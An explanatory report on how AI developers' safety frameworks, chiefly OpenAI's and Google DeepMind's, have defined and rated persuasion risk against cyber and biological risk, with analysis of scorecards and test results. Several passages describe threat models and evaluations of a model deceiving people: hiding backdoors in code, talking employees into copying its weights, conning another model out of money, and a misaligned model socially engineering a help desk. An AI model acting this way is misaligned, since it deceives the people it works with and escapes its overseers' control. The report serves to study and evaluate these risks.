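# How AI developers' safety frameworks have rated persuasion risk against cyber and biological risk

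## What are AI safety frameworks, and how can persuasion appear in them?

A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities an advanced AI developer measures in its models and what it does if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each voluntarily published one by May 2024, when sixteen companies signed a set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the signatories promised to assess their models for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. METR found that the three early frameworks had largely the same elements. Each listed threats, set thresholds for them, and described protections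 that take effect near a threshold and conditions for halting development or deployment.

AI safety frameworks deal mainly with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company addresses smaller harms in other parts of its safety work. A developer therefore includes a capability in its framework only if it believes the capability could lead to harm on that scale. Developers have given different answers at different times about whether persuasion could.

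### From threat model to threshold

A safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and by which steps. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. This gives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of its Tracked Categories, the capability areas it measures for every covered release.

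Biology is the clearest example. If a terrorist group wants to make a known pathogen but has no trained scientists, the dangerous capability is supplying the expertise it lacks. OpenAI therefore sets its High threshold at the point where a model gives meaningful help to "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

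Judging "meaningful help" requires a baseline. Uplift is the usual word for how much better a person does a task with a model than with the tools available without it. A model that recites a textbook page may look alarming but provide no uplift, because the textbook is already available. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

Developers can't test such a threshold directly, since that would mean letting a novice build a weapon, so they use proxy tests. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed the threshold. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing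 by outside experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), because a determined attacker might achieve the same setup. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

Deciding from test scores whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore takes judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, explains that a poor score on some tests can rule out a crossing, but a good score does not establish one. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not show otherwise. Google DeepMind handles the same problem by setting "alert thresholds" a little below each CCL, so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

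OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is an example of this sequence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this preliminary evidence as one reason its work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training was urgent. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

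Crossing a risk threshold changes the conditions for releasing a model but doesn't necessarily prevent its release. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them may be able to remove the safeguards. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind requires a "safety case" before general external release, which is an assessable argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

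Both companies also allow for what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but OpenAI must say so publicly and stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind considers similar models already on the market when it judges how much risk its own would add.

Developers publish much of this in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that is released with the model.

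### Capability, remaining risk and usage policy

A danger rating in a system card can be easy to misread because it may refer to what the model can do or to what is likely to happen once the model is on sale.

Capability is what a model can do when someone draws out its full ability. Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. Astra's cyber capability was Critical both before and after OpenAI added safeguards, but the safeguards could lower the chance of someone using that capability to do harm. A weaker model with poor safeguards might carry more residual risk than a stronger one with good safeguards.

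Developers have distinguished risk before and after safeguards in different ways. OpenAI (2023) rated "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" risk by running the same tests on the model without and with its safeguards. In 2025 the company called that approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. Training a model to refuse, for instance, may reduce its test score to zero, but a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore that training, may still work. Google DeepMind uses the terms "inherent" and "residual" risk.

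Unlike a safety framework, a usage policy sets rules on what customers may do with a model, and the developer enforces them through refusals, monitoring and account bans. OpenAI, for example, forbids the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. The ban applies regardless of how well a model scores on tests of persuasion, and a customer's breach of it does not delay the next release.

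Safety frameworks and usage policies overlap at one point. OpenAI lists account bans for breaches of usage policy among the safeguards it might rely on for a model over a threshold. When it relies on bans in this way, the company has to decide how to measure whether they work and how well they must work. Bans outside the framework don't have this requirement, which is the main thing that changes when a developer moves a risk from one system to the other.

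### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or manipulative. OpenAI used the word in this broad sense in 2023, when it tracked persuasion as a separate category and compared a model's output with persuasive content made by people.

Most later documents aim to separate dangerous persuasion from the rest. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. In King's example, one model gives a patient the facts needed for a sound decision about treatment, and another uses fear to push the patient into a bad one. Both may change the patient's mind, so a test that records only changed minds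 cannot distinguish them. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore measured efficacy (whether the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour) separately from propensity (how often it tried manipulative tactics). They randomly assigned participants to a model instructed to manipulate, a model without those instructions, or a comparison group with no AI, and recorded attitudes before and after.

However, "harmful manipulation" has no single definition. For its CCL, Google DeepMind asks whether a model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with people, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. OpenAI's 2026 definition concerns the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and mentions influence operations and election interference. Google DeepMind's wording suggests a person in conversation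 with a model, while OpenAI's covers campaigns whose targets may never learn that a model wrote what they read.

The harm can also begin in two ways. One is misuse, in which a person directs the model. A fraudster might try to collect passwords by having a model write to thousands of office workers, tailoring each message to the recipient's job and colleagues. In 2023, OpenAI listed this technique, called spear phishing, among the uses that a moderately persuasive model would assist.

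A misaligned model acts on aims that neither its developer nor its user gave it. For example, a model carrying out a cyberattack that nobody ordered might need access to a locked account, write to the help desk posing as an employee, and persuade a technician to reset the password. A usage policy would do little to prevent this, because no customer has broken a rule. In 2025, OpenAI allowed for something close to this case under Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level threat, without human direction. The definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving access.

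Long-range Autonomy is a Research Category, an area that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. Persuasion still appears in OpenAI's 2025 framework as one step in another threat. In 2023, the company grouped its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion, but by 2025 it had removed persuasion as a category and left other persuasion risks to usage policy and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's 2026 document names manipulation as a risk without setting levels for it, while Google DeepMind gives manipulation its own threshold. Whether a developer "covers" persuasion therefore depends on which of these arrangements is in force.

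How a framework treats persuasion affects what a developer can claim about a model it has cleared. An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities a catastrophe would need, so it covers only the capabilities the developer has listed. Google DeepMind's rules use this argument. They accept any model that reaches none of the company's thresholds, on the ground that such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to the risks in question. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence in releasing them.

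### The documents in order

Five documents contain most of the history. There may soon be a sixth, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, with persuasion as one of four tracked categories, beside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
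- 15 April 2025: version 2 of the same framework, which OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Persuasion is no longer a category.
- 22 September 2025: version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced its CCL for harmful manipulation.
- 17 April 2026: version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. The manipulation CCL remains, with the label "exploratory". The company adds a lower tier of thresholds in some other areas and none for manipulation.
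- May 2026: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks and sets no levels for it.

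## How did OpenAI's 2023 scale define persuasion, cyber and biological risk?

Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in every tracked category. "Low" meant that a type of risk was not yet a significant problem, and "critical" meant the highest level of concern. OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Its definition of catastrophe was similar to its later definition of severe harm.

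According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted on Twitter that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

The table paraphrases the levels for persuasion, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). It leaves out model autonomy, the fourth category.

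| Level | Persuasion | Cybersecurity | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content persuades about as well as a low-quality article. | The model helps attackers only with non-programming work, such as translation or data analysis, and cannot carry out parts of an attack. | Information is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. |
| Medium | Content persuades about as well as typical human writing (an op-ed in a reputable newspaper) or a conversation with a typical person. | The model makes operators much more productive at key tasks in an attack, for example with a more than twofold time saving. | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. |
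| High | Content persuades about as well as a "country-wide change agent". | With tools and no human help, the model finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems and shows how to exploit them, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. | The model enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a threat. |
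| Critical | Content can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. | With tools and no human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, gives anyone meaningfully better help in creating a known one, or completes the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human help. |

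OpenAI called its estimates of the levels from medium upwards "speculative" and expected research to change them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a generally favourable review, the blogger thezvi called the persuasion levels "far too vague" and asked for numbers. Thezvi also mentioned a biologist who had dismissed the proposed biology tests as nonsense, but thought this too harsh for a document that was not yet meant to be a working laboratory procedure.

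### Persuasion at almost no cost

OpenAI defined a model's persuasive capability as the level of human persuasion that the model could "commoditize", or make cheap and plentiful. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort. OpenAI's examples were a one-to-one conversation in a grassroots campaign and a highly polished podcast. But a model could make all content up to its own level of skill nearly free to produce. For example, a model that writes as persuasively as an average newspaper columnist would make average columns plentiful, but great speeches would remain as scarce as before.

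On this view, a model can be dangerous even if it is no more persuasive than people are. OpenAI compared the effect of a model rated medium to hiring a "large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". Besides spear phishing, it expected such a model to significantly aid biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams. For example, fraudsters who can write a hundred personal letters a week by hand could use the model to send a hundred thousand of the same quality.

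*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, had already argued that language models might rival human-written content at low cost, and that cheaper propaganda could tempt more people to run influence campaigns.

But writing a message is only part of persuading people. Someone also has to get it in front of them, often repeatedly and from a source they trust. OpenAI later acknowledged this in February 2025, when it assessed deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* says real-world persuasion risk also depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. The 2023 levels don't measure any of these directly.

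OpenAI also argued in that system card that deep research was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and had tight usage limits. The argument seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 definition, which assumed that anything a model could write would be nearly free to produce.

### The deployment rule

OpenAI promised to deploy a model only if it was rated medium risk or lower in every category after mitigations, and to continue developing a model only if it was rated high or lower. A high rating before mitigations also required tighter security against theft. A rating in one category was enough to trigger these commitments, so a high rating for persuasion after mitigations would block a release just as a high rating for biological weapons would.

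OpenAI worked through an imaginary case of a newly trained model that rates high on persuasion:

- The team that runs the tests reports the rating, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence.
- OpenAI holds back the model and secures it against thieves, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups.
- Staff propose mitigations to bring the risk down to medium, and the company's leadership approves the plan.
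- Further tests, and an outside audit if OpenAI can find qualified auditors, confirm that the mitigations work. OpenAI then releases the model.

The rule therefore allowed OpenAI to release a model with high capability if the mitigations were good enough, and OpenAI noted that restricting access to trusted customers might count as a mitigation. The rule lasted until April 2025, when, as Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers.

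### Did "medium" mean the same thing in each category?

When OpenAI released its model o3-mini in early 2025, it published the four risk ratings together, with one legend running from low to critical and one deployment rule underneath. From this layout, most readers would assume that a model rated medium for both persuasion and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risk posed about the same amount of risk in each.

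OpenAI's 2023 scale set a lower threshold for medium risk in persuasion than in CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). A model was low risk in CBRN if it only matched existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines. In persuasion, matching typical human writing was enough for a medium rating, and only a less persuasive model was rated low.

The categories also differ in whom OpenAI used for comparison. Almost everyone has some practice at persuasion, so a "typical" persuader is an ordinary person. Hardly anyone can break into a computer network or produce a pathogen, so OpenAI defined medium risk in those categories by how much a model helps people who already can. For cybersecurity, it described carrying out an attack as a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience, and required a large gain in productivity. For CBRN, it required meaningfully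 better help for experts, such as practical know-how or information about specific suppliers.

A model exactly as good as an average person at everything would rate medium on persuasion but low on cybersecurity and CBRN. It would be about as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person, which is one of OpenAI's two examples of medium persuasion. It could translate stolen emails for a hacker but couldn't turn a known software flaw into an attack, so it would rate low on cybersecurity. It would rate low on CBRN because it could provide less information about pathogens than a textbook.

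OpenAI's illustrative scorecard, which used invented results, showed a model with medium risk for persuasion and low risk for both cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats before mitigations.

GPT-4, the company's leading model when it wrote the framework, came fairly close to the pattern as well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes what outside experts found when they probed early versions of the model:

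- On propaganda, GPT-4 could "rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor.
- On weapons, it sometimes cut several hours from research that people would otherwise do with a search engine, but access to it was not enough to produce a weapon, and its answers were often vague or wrong.
- On hacking, it could draft phishing emails and explain some flaws in code, but it was no improvement on existing tools for exploiting them.

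On a natural reading of the later scale, GPT-4 was medium for persuasion, low for cybersecurity, and low or borderline for CBRN. But thezvi read the same definitions and guessed that it was low on persuasion and medium on cybersecurity. Neither reading rests on tests designed for the scale, so neither deserves much weight. Still, the disagreement suggests that the definitions left a lot to the judgment of the person applying them.

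*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety level as an ordinal measurement of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. An ordinal scale ranks things without giving the distances between them. The paper mainly analyzes Anthropic's levels but extends the analysis to OpenAI's framework. On this reading, OpenAI's 2023 scale ranks high persuasion risk as worse than medium persuasion risk, but it doesn't establish whether medium persuasion risk is as bad as medium cyber risk. That comparison would need a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and OpenAI did not define its levels in one.

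OpenAI could reply that the labels were meant to trigger the same response, not to express the same amount of harm. "Medium" meant that the company was prepared to release the model, and "high" meant that it was not. This is a fair defence of the deployment rule, and the cost argument gives some reason for setting medium persuasion at human parity, since textbooks are already cheap to copy and human conversation isn't. But on this reading, a scorecard shows which of OpenAI's thresholds a model has crossed, not which of its capabilities is the most dangerous.

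*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises OpenAI for encouraging the deployment of "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and gives o1's persuasion rating as its example. Under the scale in force at the time, that rating meant that o1 wrote about as persuasively as people do. The word "medium" is poor evidence of a capability for severe harm, though the risk may have been real.

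OpenAI's practical tests departed further from the levels' definitions. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model tries to find hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. Deep research reached the medium indicator by solving 47% of the professional-level challenges without web access, while o3-mini, at 21%, stayed low. These scores measure what a model can do by itself, whereas the 2023 definition concerned how much time it saves a human operator.

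### Could anyone test for a "country-wide change agent"?

The Medium level of persuasion risk could at least be tested. A researcher can show one group an article by a model and another group an article by a professional writer, then compare how much each group's opinions change. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-4o in 2024 and, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), registered its thresholds in advance.

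The high level is much harder to interpret. OpenAI required content "empirically comparable" in persuasive effect to a country-wide change agent, which it said could dramatically affect elections. It didn't explain who counts as such an agent. The review by thezvi took the phrase to mean the people and groups who succeed in persuading others at scale, called it an odd term, and asked how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions.

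Even with a list of such people, it would be hard to separate the effect of their words from other sources of influence. A national leader or famous campaigner also has a reputation, an organisation, press coverage and years to repeat the message. Very roughly, the effect on a country is the number of people reached, multiplied by the average change in each person, multiplied by the share of that change that lasts. An experiment with a few thousand participants can estimate the average change and, with a follow-up survey, how long it lasts, but not how many people a campaign would reach. A model with ordinary persuasive skill could have a national effect if someone used it to contact enough voters, and OpenAI had already described a medium model as able to affect politics by supplying cheap labour. The boundary between medium and high is therefore unclear.

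Fully testing a model's persuasion risk would mean trying to change the politics of a real country, which no developer could responsibly do. Making a biological weapon as a test would also be irresponsible, so OpenAI tests models on the separate stages of making one. There is no comparable list of steps for changing public opinion across a country.

In practice, OpenAI substituted a comparison with human writers. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) says o1 did not reach the high level because it "does not outperform top human writers". One of the main tests used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators graded these and earlier human replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen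 human one, so 50% would mean parity. The company's models scored about 80–90%, and it reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%.

This is a reasonable test of written argument, but probably no one would have guessed it from the phrase "country-wide change agent". The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their own opinions. A score of 95% is also less impressive than it may sound, because about one in twenty human replies on Reddit would rank as high, and replies that persuasive do not swing elections.

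The medium band for persuasion was very wide, running from parity with a typical person to an undefined point somewhere near the most influential people in a country. In OpenAI's illustrative scorecard, a digital "friend" that shifted people's political beliefs significantly more than a human friend did was rated only medium. The deployment rule applied to persuasion only from high upwards, so its effect depended on a level that OpenAI had no direct way to test for.

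### Deception and social engineering

The illustrative scorecard gives an idea of the deception and social engineering tests that OpenAI grouped under persuasion:

- whether a model can write a phishing email that gets employees to enter their login details on a fake site
- whether a biology laboratory approves subtly dangerous research proposals that a model has written
- whether employees run code in which ChatGPT has hidden a backdoor, a concealed way into a system
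- whether a model can convince employees to try to copy its weights to a new location.

These tests measure whether a model can get one particular person to make one particular mistake, not whether it can write a persuasive op-ed. That ability might be enough for a thief, or for a model acting against its developer's wishes. But OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by how effective a model's content is in general, so it is unclear how it would have rated a model that wrote dull articles but could reliably talk an engineer into copying its weights. OpenAI's reasons for the critical level include "extracting secrets", but a model reaches that level only if it can convince almost anyone.

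Later tests did not make clear where a model belonged on the persuasion scale. In MakeMeSay, which OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes as a measure of deception, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without making it suspicious. A version of o3-mini without safety mitigations won 73% of its games against GPT-4o, which played the part of a human. This result doesn't show how often the model would fool a person, and there is no clear way to convert it into a position between a typical op-ed and a country-wide change agent.

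OpenAI mentioned phishing under cybersecurity as well as persuasion. When explaining medium cyber capability, it named phishing as one of the known methods that a model might help less skilled attackers use faster. OpenAI said that its categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped some risks together partly for operational efficiency.

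## Why was persuasion rated medium first, and what did later scorecards show?

On 8 August 2024, OpenAI published a scorecard for GPT-4o, a model that could work with text, images and sound. The *GPT-4o System Card* rated the model medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

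The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion, and OpenAI described the model's persuasive abilities as only marginally above the medium threshold. That rating was based on the model's text. OpenAI tested its voice separately and rated that low.

### The GPT-4o experiments

In the text study, GPT-4o wrote articles and acted as a chatbot on political topics. OpenAI measured how much each changed participants' opinions and compared this with the effect of articles by professional writers. A chart in the online version of the *GPT-4o System Card* covers abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, with separate results for "liberal" and "conservative". Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the professional articles, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI didn't list the twelve, but they are probably the combinations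 of three topics, two political leanings and two formats (article and chatbot).

The voice study also tested whether the effects lasted. More than 3,800 people took part, all in US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. Some participants listened to an audio clip from GPT-4o or a person, and others talked with GPT-4o or a person. OpenAI measured the change in their hypothetical party preference, then asked again a week later.

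| Effect on party preference | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip, immediately | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% |
| Conversation, immediately | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% |
| Audio clip, a week later | −0.72% | 1.19% | |
| Conversation, a week later | 0.82% | 1.78% | |

The effects come from a chart in the online card. OpenAI's published ratios of 78% for clips and 65% for conversations show which figure belongs to which condition.

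GPT-4o's voice was clearly less persuasive than a person's, particularly in conversation. Most of the effect disappeared within a week for both human and AI speakers. Human conversations kept about a fifth of their effect, and GPT-4o's kept about a seventh. The negative figure for GPT-4o's clips means opinion had moved slightly in the opposite direction, most likely by chance.

These results are mildly reassuring about a single clip or conversation, but they are weak evidence about a campaign that reaches the same person every day or a chatbot that someone talks to for months. In December 2024, OpenAI called its tests a lower bound on risk and gave repeated interactions over weeks or months as an example of what they could miss.

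### Hacking and biology on the same scorecard

GPT-4o was far below medium risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave it 172 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, with standard tools and ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started with a sensible plan but failed to switch to another when the first didn't work.

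The biology results were less clear. OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about making a biological threat, randomly assigning them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that never refused. It also tested GPT-4o on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up in a laboratory. GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI took its most common answer out of ten attempts.

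GPT-4o's biology score isn't obviously low. In December, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% on what appears to be the same set of questions, while the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. OpenAI therefore rated GPT-4o low for biology even though it seems to have beaten a typical expert on a biology test, and medium for persuasion even though it failed to beat professional writers overall.

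Persuasion was rated medium first partly because OpenAI had set a lower bar for medium in persuasion than in biology. The tests also differ in how directly they measure the danger. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from making a pathogen, so a high score is weak evidence of risk. Writing a persuasive political article, however, is close to what a propagandist would do with the model. A language model could therefore reach medium in persuasion through its strongest skill, writing.

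### How the rating depended on the decision rule

OpenAI set its persuasion thresholds in advance, which protects against choosing a convenient rule after seeing the results. But it didn't state the thresholds in the card, and the published results for text could justify either rating. Here are four rules it might have used for medium:

- The AI text must beat professional articles overall. GPT-4o rates low.
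- The AI text must beat them in most comparisons. GPT-4o rates low, with three wins out of twelve.
- The AI text must beat them in at least a few comparisons. GPT-4o rates medium.
- The AI text must come close to them overall. GPT-4o could rate either way, because "not more persuasive" might mean a near tie or a clear defeat.

The 2023 definition most naturally means coming close overall, but OpenAI mentioned the three wins when it explained the result, which suggests that it counted individual comparisons.

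How strong the evidence from three wins is depends on what OpenAI counted as a win. Suppose a win meant a result that a statistical test would produce by luck 5% of the time if GPT-4o and the professionals were equally persuasive. If they were, the chance of at least one win in twelve comparisons would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, but the chance of three or more would be only about 2%. Under that definition, the result is decent evidence that GPT-4o was more persuasive than professional writers in some settings.

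But if a win only meant a higher average, an equally persuasive model should win about six times out of twelve. Three wins would then be a slightly poor result. (Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent. They probably weren't, since the articles and chatbots competed against the same human articles.)

There is a reasonable case for counting individual wins. A propagandist can choose the topics and audiences on which the model works best, so its average performance may understate the risk. But the rule becomes easier to trigger as researchers divide the data more finely. A study with forty comparisons would produce more wins than one with twelve, even with the same model.

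OpenAI published only overall results for voice, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o's voice was also more persuasive than people on some topics or with some groups. The voice study measured party preference instead of opinions on issues, too. So the medium rating for text and the low rating for voice don't show that GPT-4o wrote more persuasively than it spoke.

"Borderline" seems like a fair description of this. The scorecard was much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was more dangerous for persuasion than for hacking or biology.

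### When the other categories reached medium

Persuasion was the only category rated medium for just five weeks. The table shows the ratings in OpenAI's system cards from August 2024 to February 2025.

| Model | Card published | Persuasion | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Medium (borderline) | Low (biology) | Low | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
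| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

From September, OpenAI described its test results as "indicators" of a risk level. If a result reached or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group examined the data more closely before deciding the rating. The ratings were therefore judgements and did not follow automatically from scores.

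CBRN reached medium with o1-preview and o1-mini, the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In one test, biology experts compared the models' answers with those that other experts had written with internet access. They judged o1-preview's answer more accurate 72% of the time and GPT-4o's about 52% of the time. Results on the tacit-knowledge questions barely changed, so the rise to medium seems to have come from longer and more practical answers. OpenAI thought the risk was limited because the experts already had most of the skills, and a model couldn't replace the laboratory experience that novices lacked.

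Autonomy followed with a medium rating in January, mainly because o3-mini was good at programming. OpenAI reported that a version with tools solved 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The same model scored 0% at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, although OpenAI suspected that confusion over the tools caused the low score.

Cybersecurity was the last to reach medium, more than six months after persuasion. OpenAI gave deep research the same rating in all four categories.

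Two days later, the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated OpenAI's largest model low for cybersecurity and autonomy again. Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 wasn't trained to reason at length, and it solved only 2% of the professional hacking challenges. But it was still rated medium for persuasion, and it did better than most earlier models on OpenAI's persuasion tests. This is some evidence that persuasion and hacking skills don't have to improve together.

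### The Reddit comparison

After GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to cheaper persuasion tests. None of the four it used for o1-preview measured whether a person had changed their mind.

The main one was the ChangeMyView comparison with Reddit replies, described earlier, for which OpenAI collected 3,000 grades. In September 2024, OpenAI reported these chances of a model's reply outscoring a human one:

- GPT-3.5: 50%
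- o1-mini: 70%
- GPT-4o: 78%
- o1-preview: 82%

The most surprising score is GPT-3.5's 50%, which means its replies were as persuasive as the human ones. Models of that family powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, a year before OpenAI wrote its framework. OpenAI had chosen persuasive human replies, so the comparison was not particularly easy. If the test is any guide, persuasion was rated medium first because models had already reached that level when OpenAI drew up the scale.

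These scores call for some caution because the evaluators weren't the people whose views the replies were meant to change. The posts were also public, so a model may have seen some of them, along with the best human replies, during training.

The scores were not very stable either. In December, OpenAI put o1-mini in the 80–90% range, at least ten points above its September result. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and o1-preview in the meantime, which could explain changes in their scores, but it gave no such reason for o1-mini. A ten-point shift matters because the models were by then only five to fifteen points short of OpenAI's 95% mark for superhuman performance.

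A second test compared models with each other. People saw two short political messages, as if on social media, and chose the more persuasive one. The released version of o1-preview beat GPT-4o 54% of the time in September, but by December a newer GPT-4o had overtaken it. OpenAI could use this test to check whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last, and none was. The test couldn't compare models with human writers, and the medium and high levels depended on that comparison.

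### Two games between models

The other two tests were games in which one model tried to manipulate another. GPT-4o always played the victim.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the victim, which is told that it has just received $100 and should be rational about how to use it. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often the con artist got a payment and what share of the available money it took.

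In MakeMeSay, the codeword game, the manipulator has to get the victim to say an ordinary word such as "crate" without saying it first. OpenAI then tells the victim about the game and asks it to guess the word. The manipulator wins only if the victim can't.

| Model | Conversations with a payment | Share of money taken | Codeword games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26% |
| o1-mini, before mitigations | 14.8% | 2.1% | 48% |
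| o1-mini, after mitigations | 0.7% | 0.1% | 39% |
| o1-preview, before mitigations | 25.8% | 4.6% | 50% |
| o1-preview, after mitigations | 11.6% | 3.2% | 49% |
| o3-mini, before mitigations | 79% | 9% | 73% |

OpenAI published the o3-mini figures in January 2025 and the rest in September 2024. In less than five months, the highest payment rate rose from 26% to 79%, while the persuasion rating stayed at medium.

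That isn't necessarily a contradiction. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", and neither had a human score to compare with. Without knowing how often a skilled human con artist would get money out of GPT-4o, we can't use a rate of 79% to place a model above or below "top human writers". The payments o3-mini got were also small, averaging about $11 of the $100.

The larger problem is that the victim, GPT-4o, had no money to lose and no one to ask for advice. It may have gone along with a story because it treated the conversation as role play. Using the same victim every time makes the models easier to compare, but a model could do well by exploiting a weakness specific to GPT-4o.

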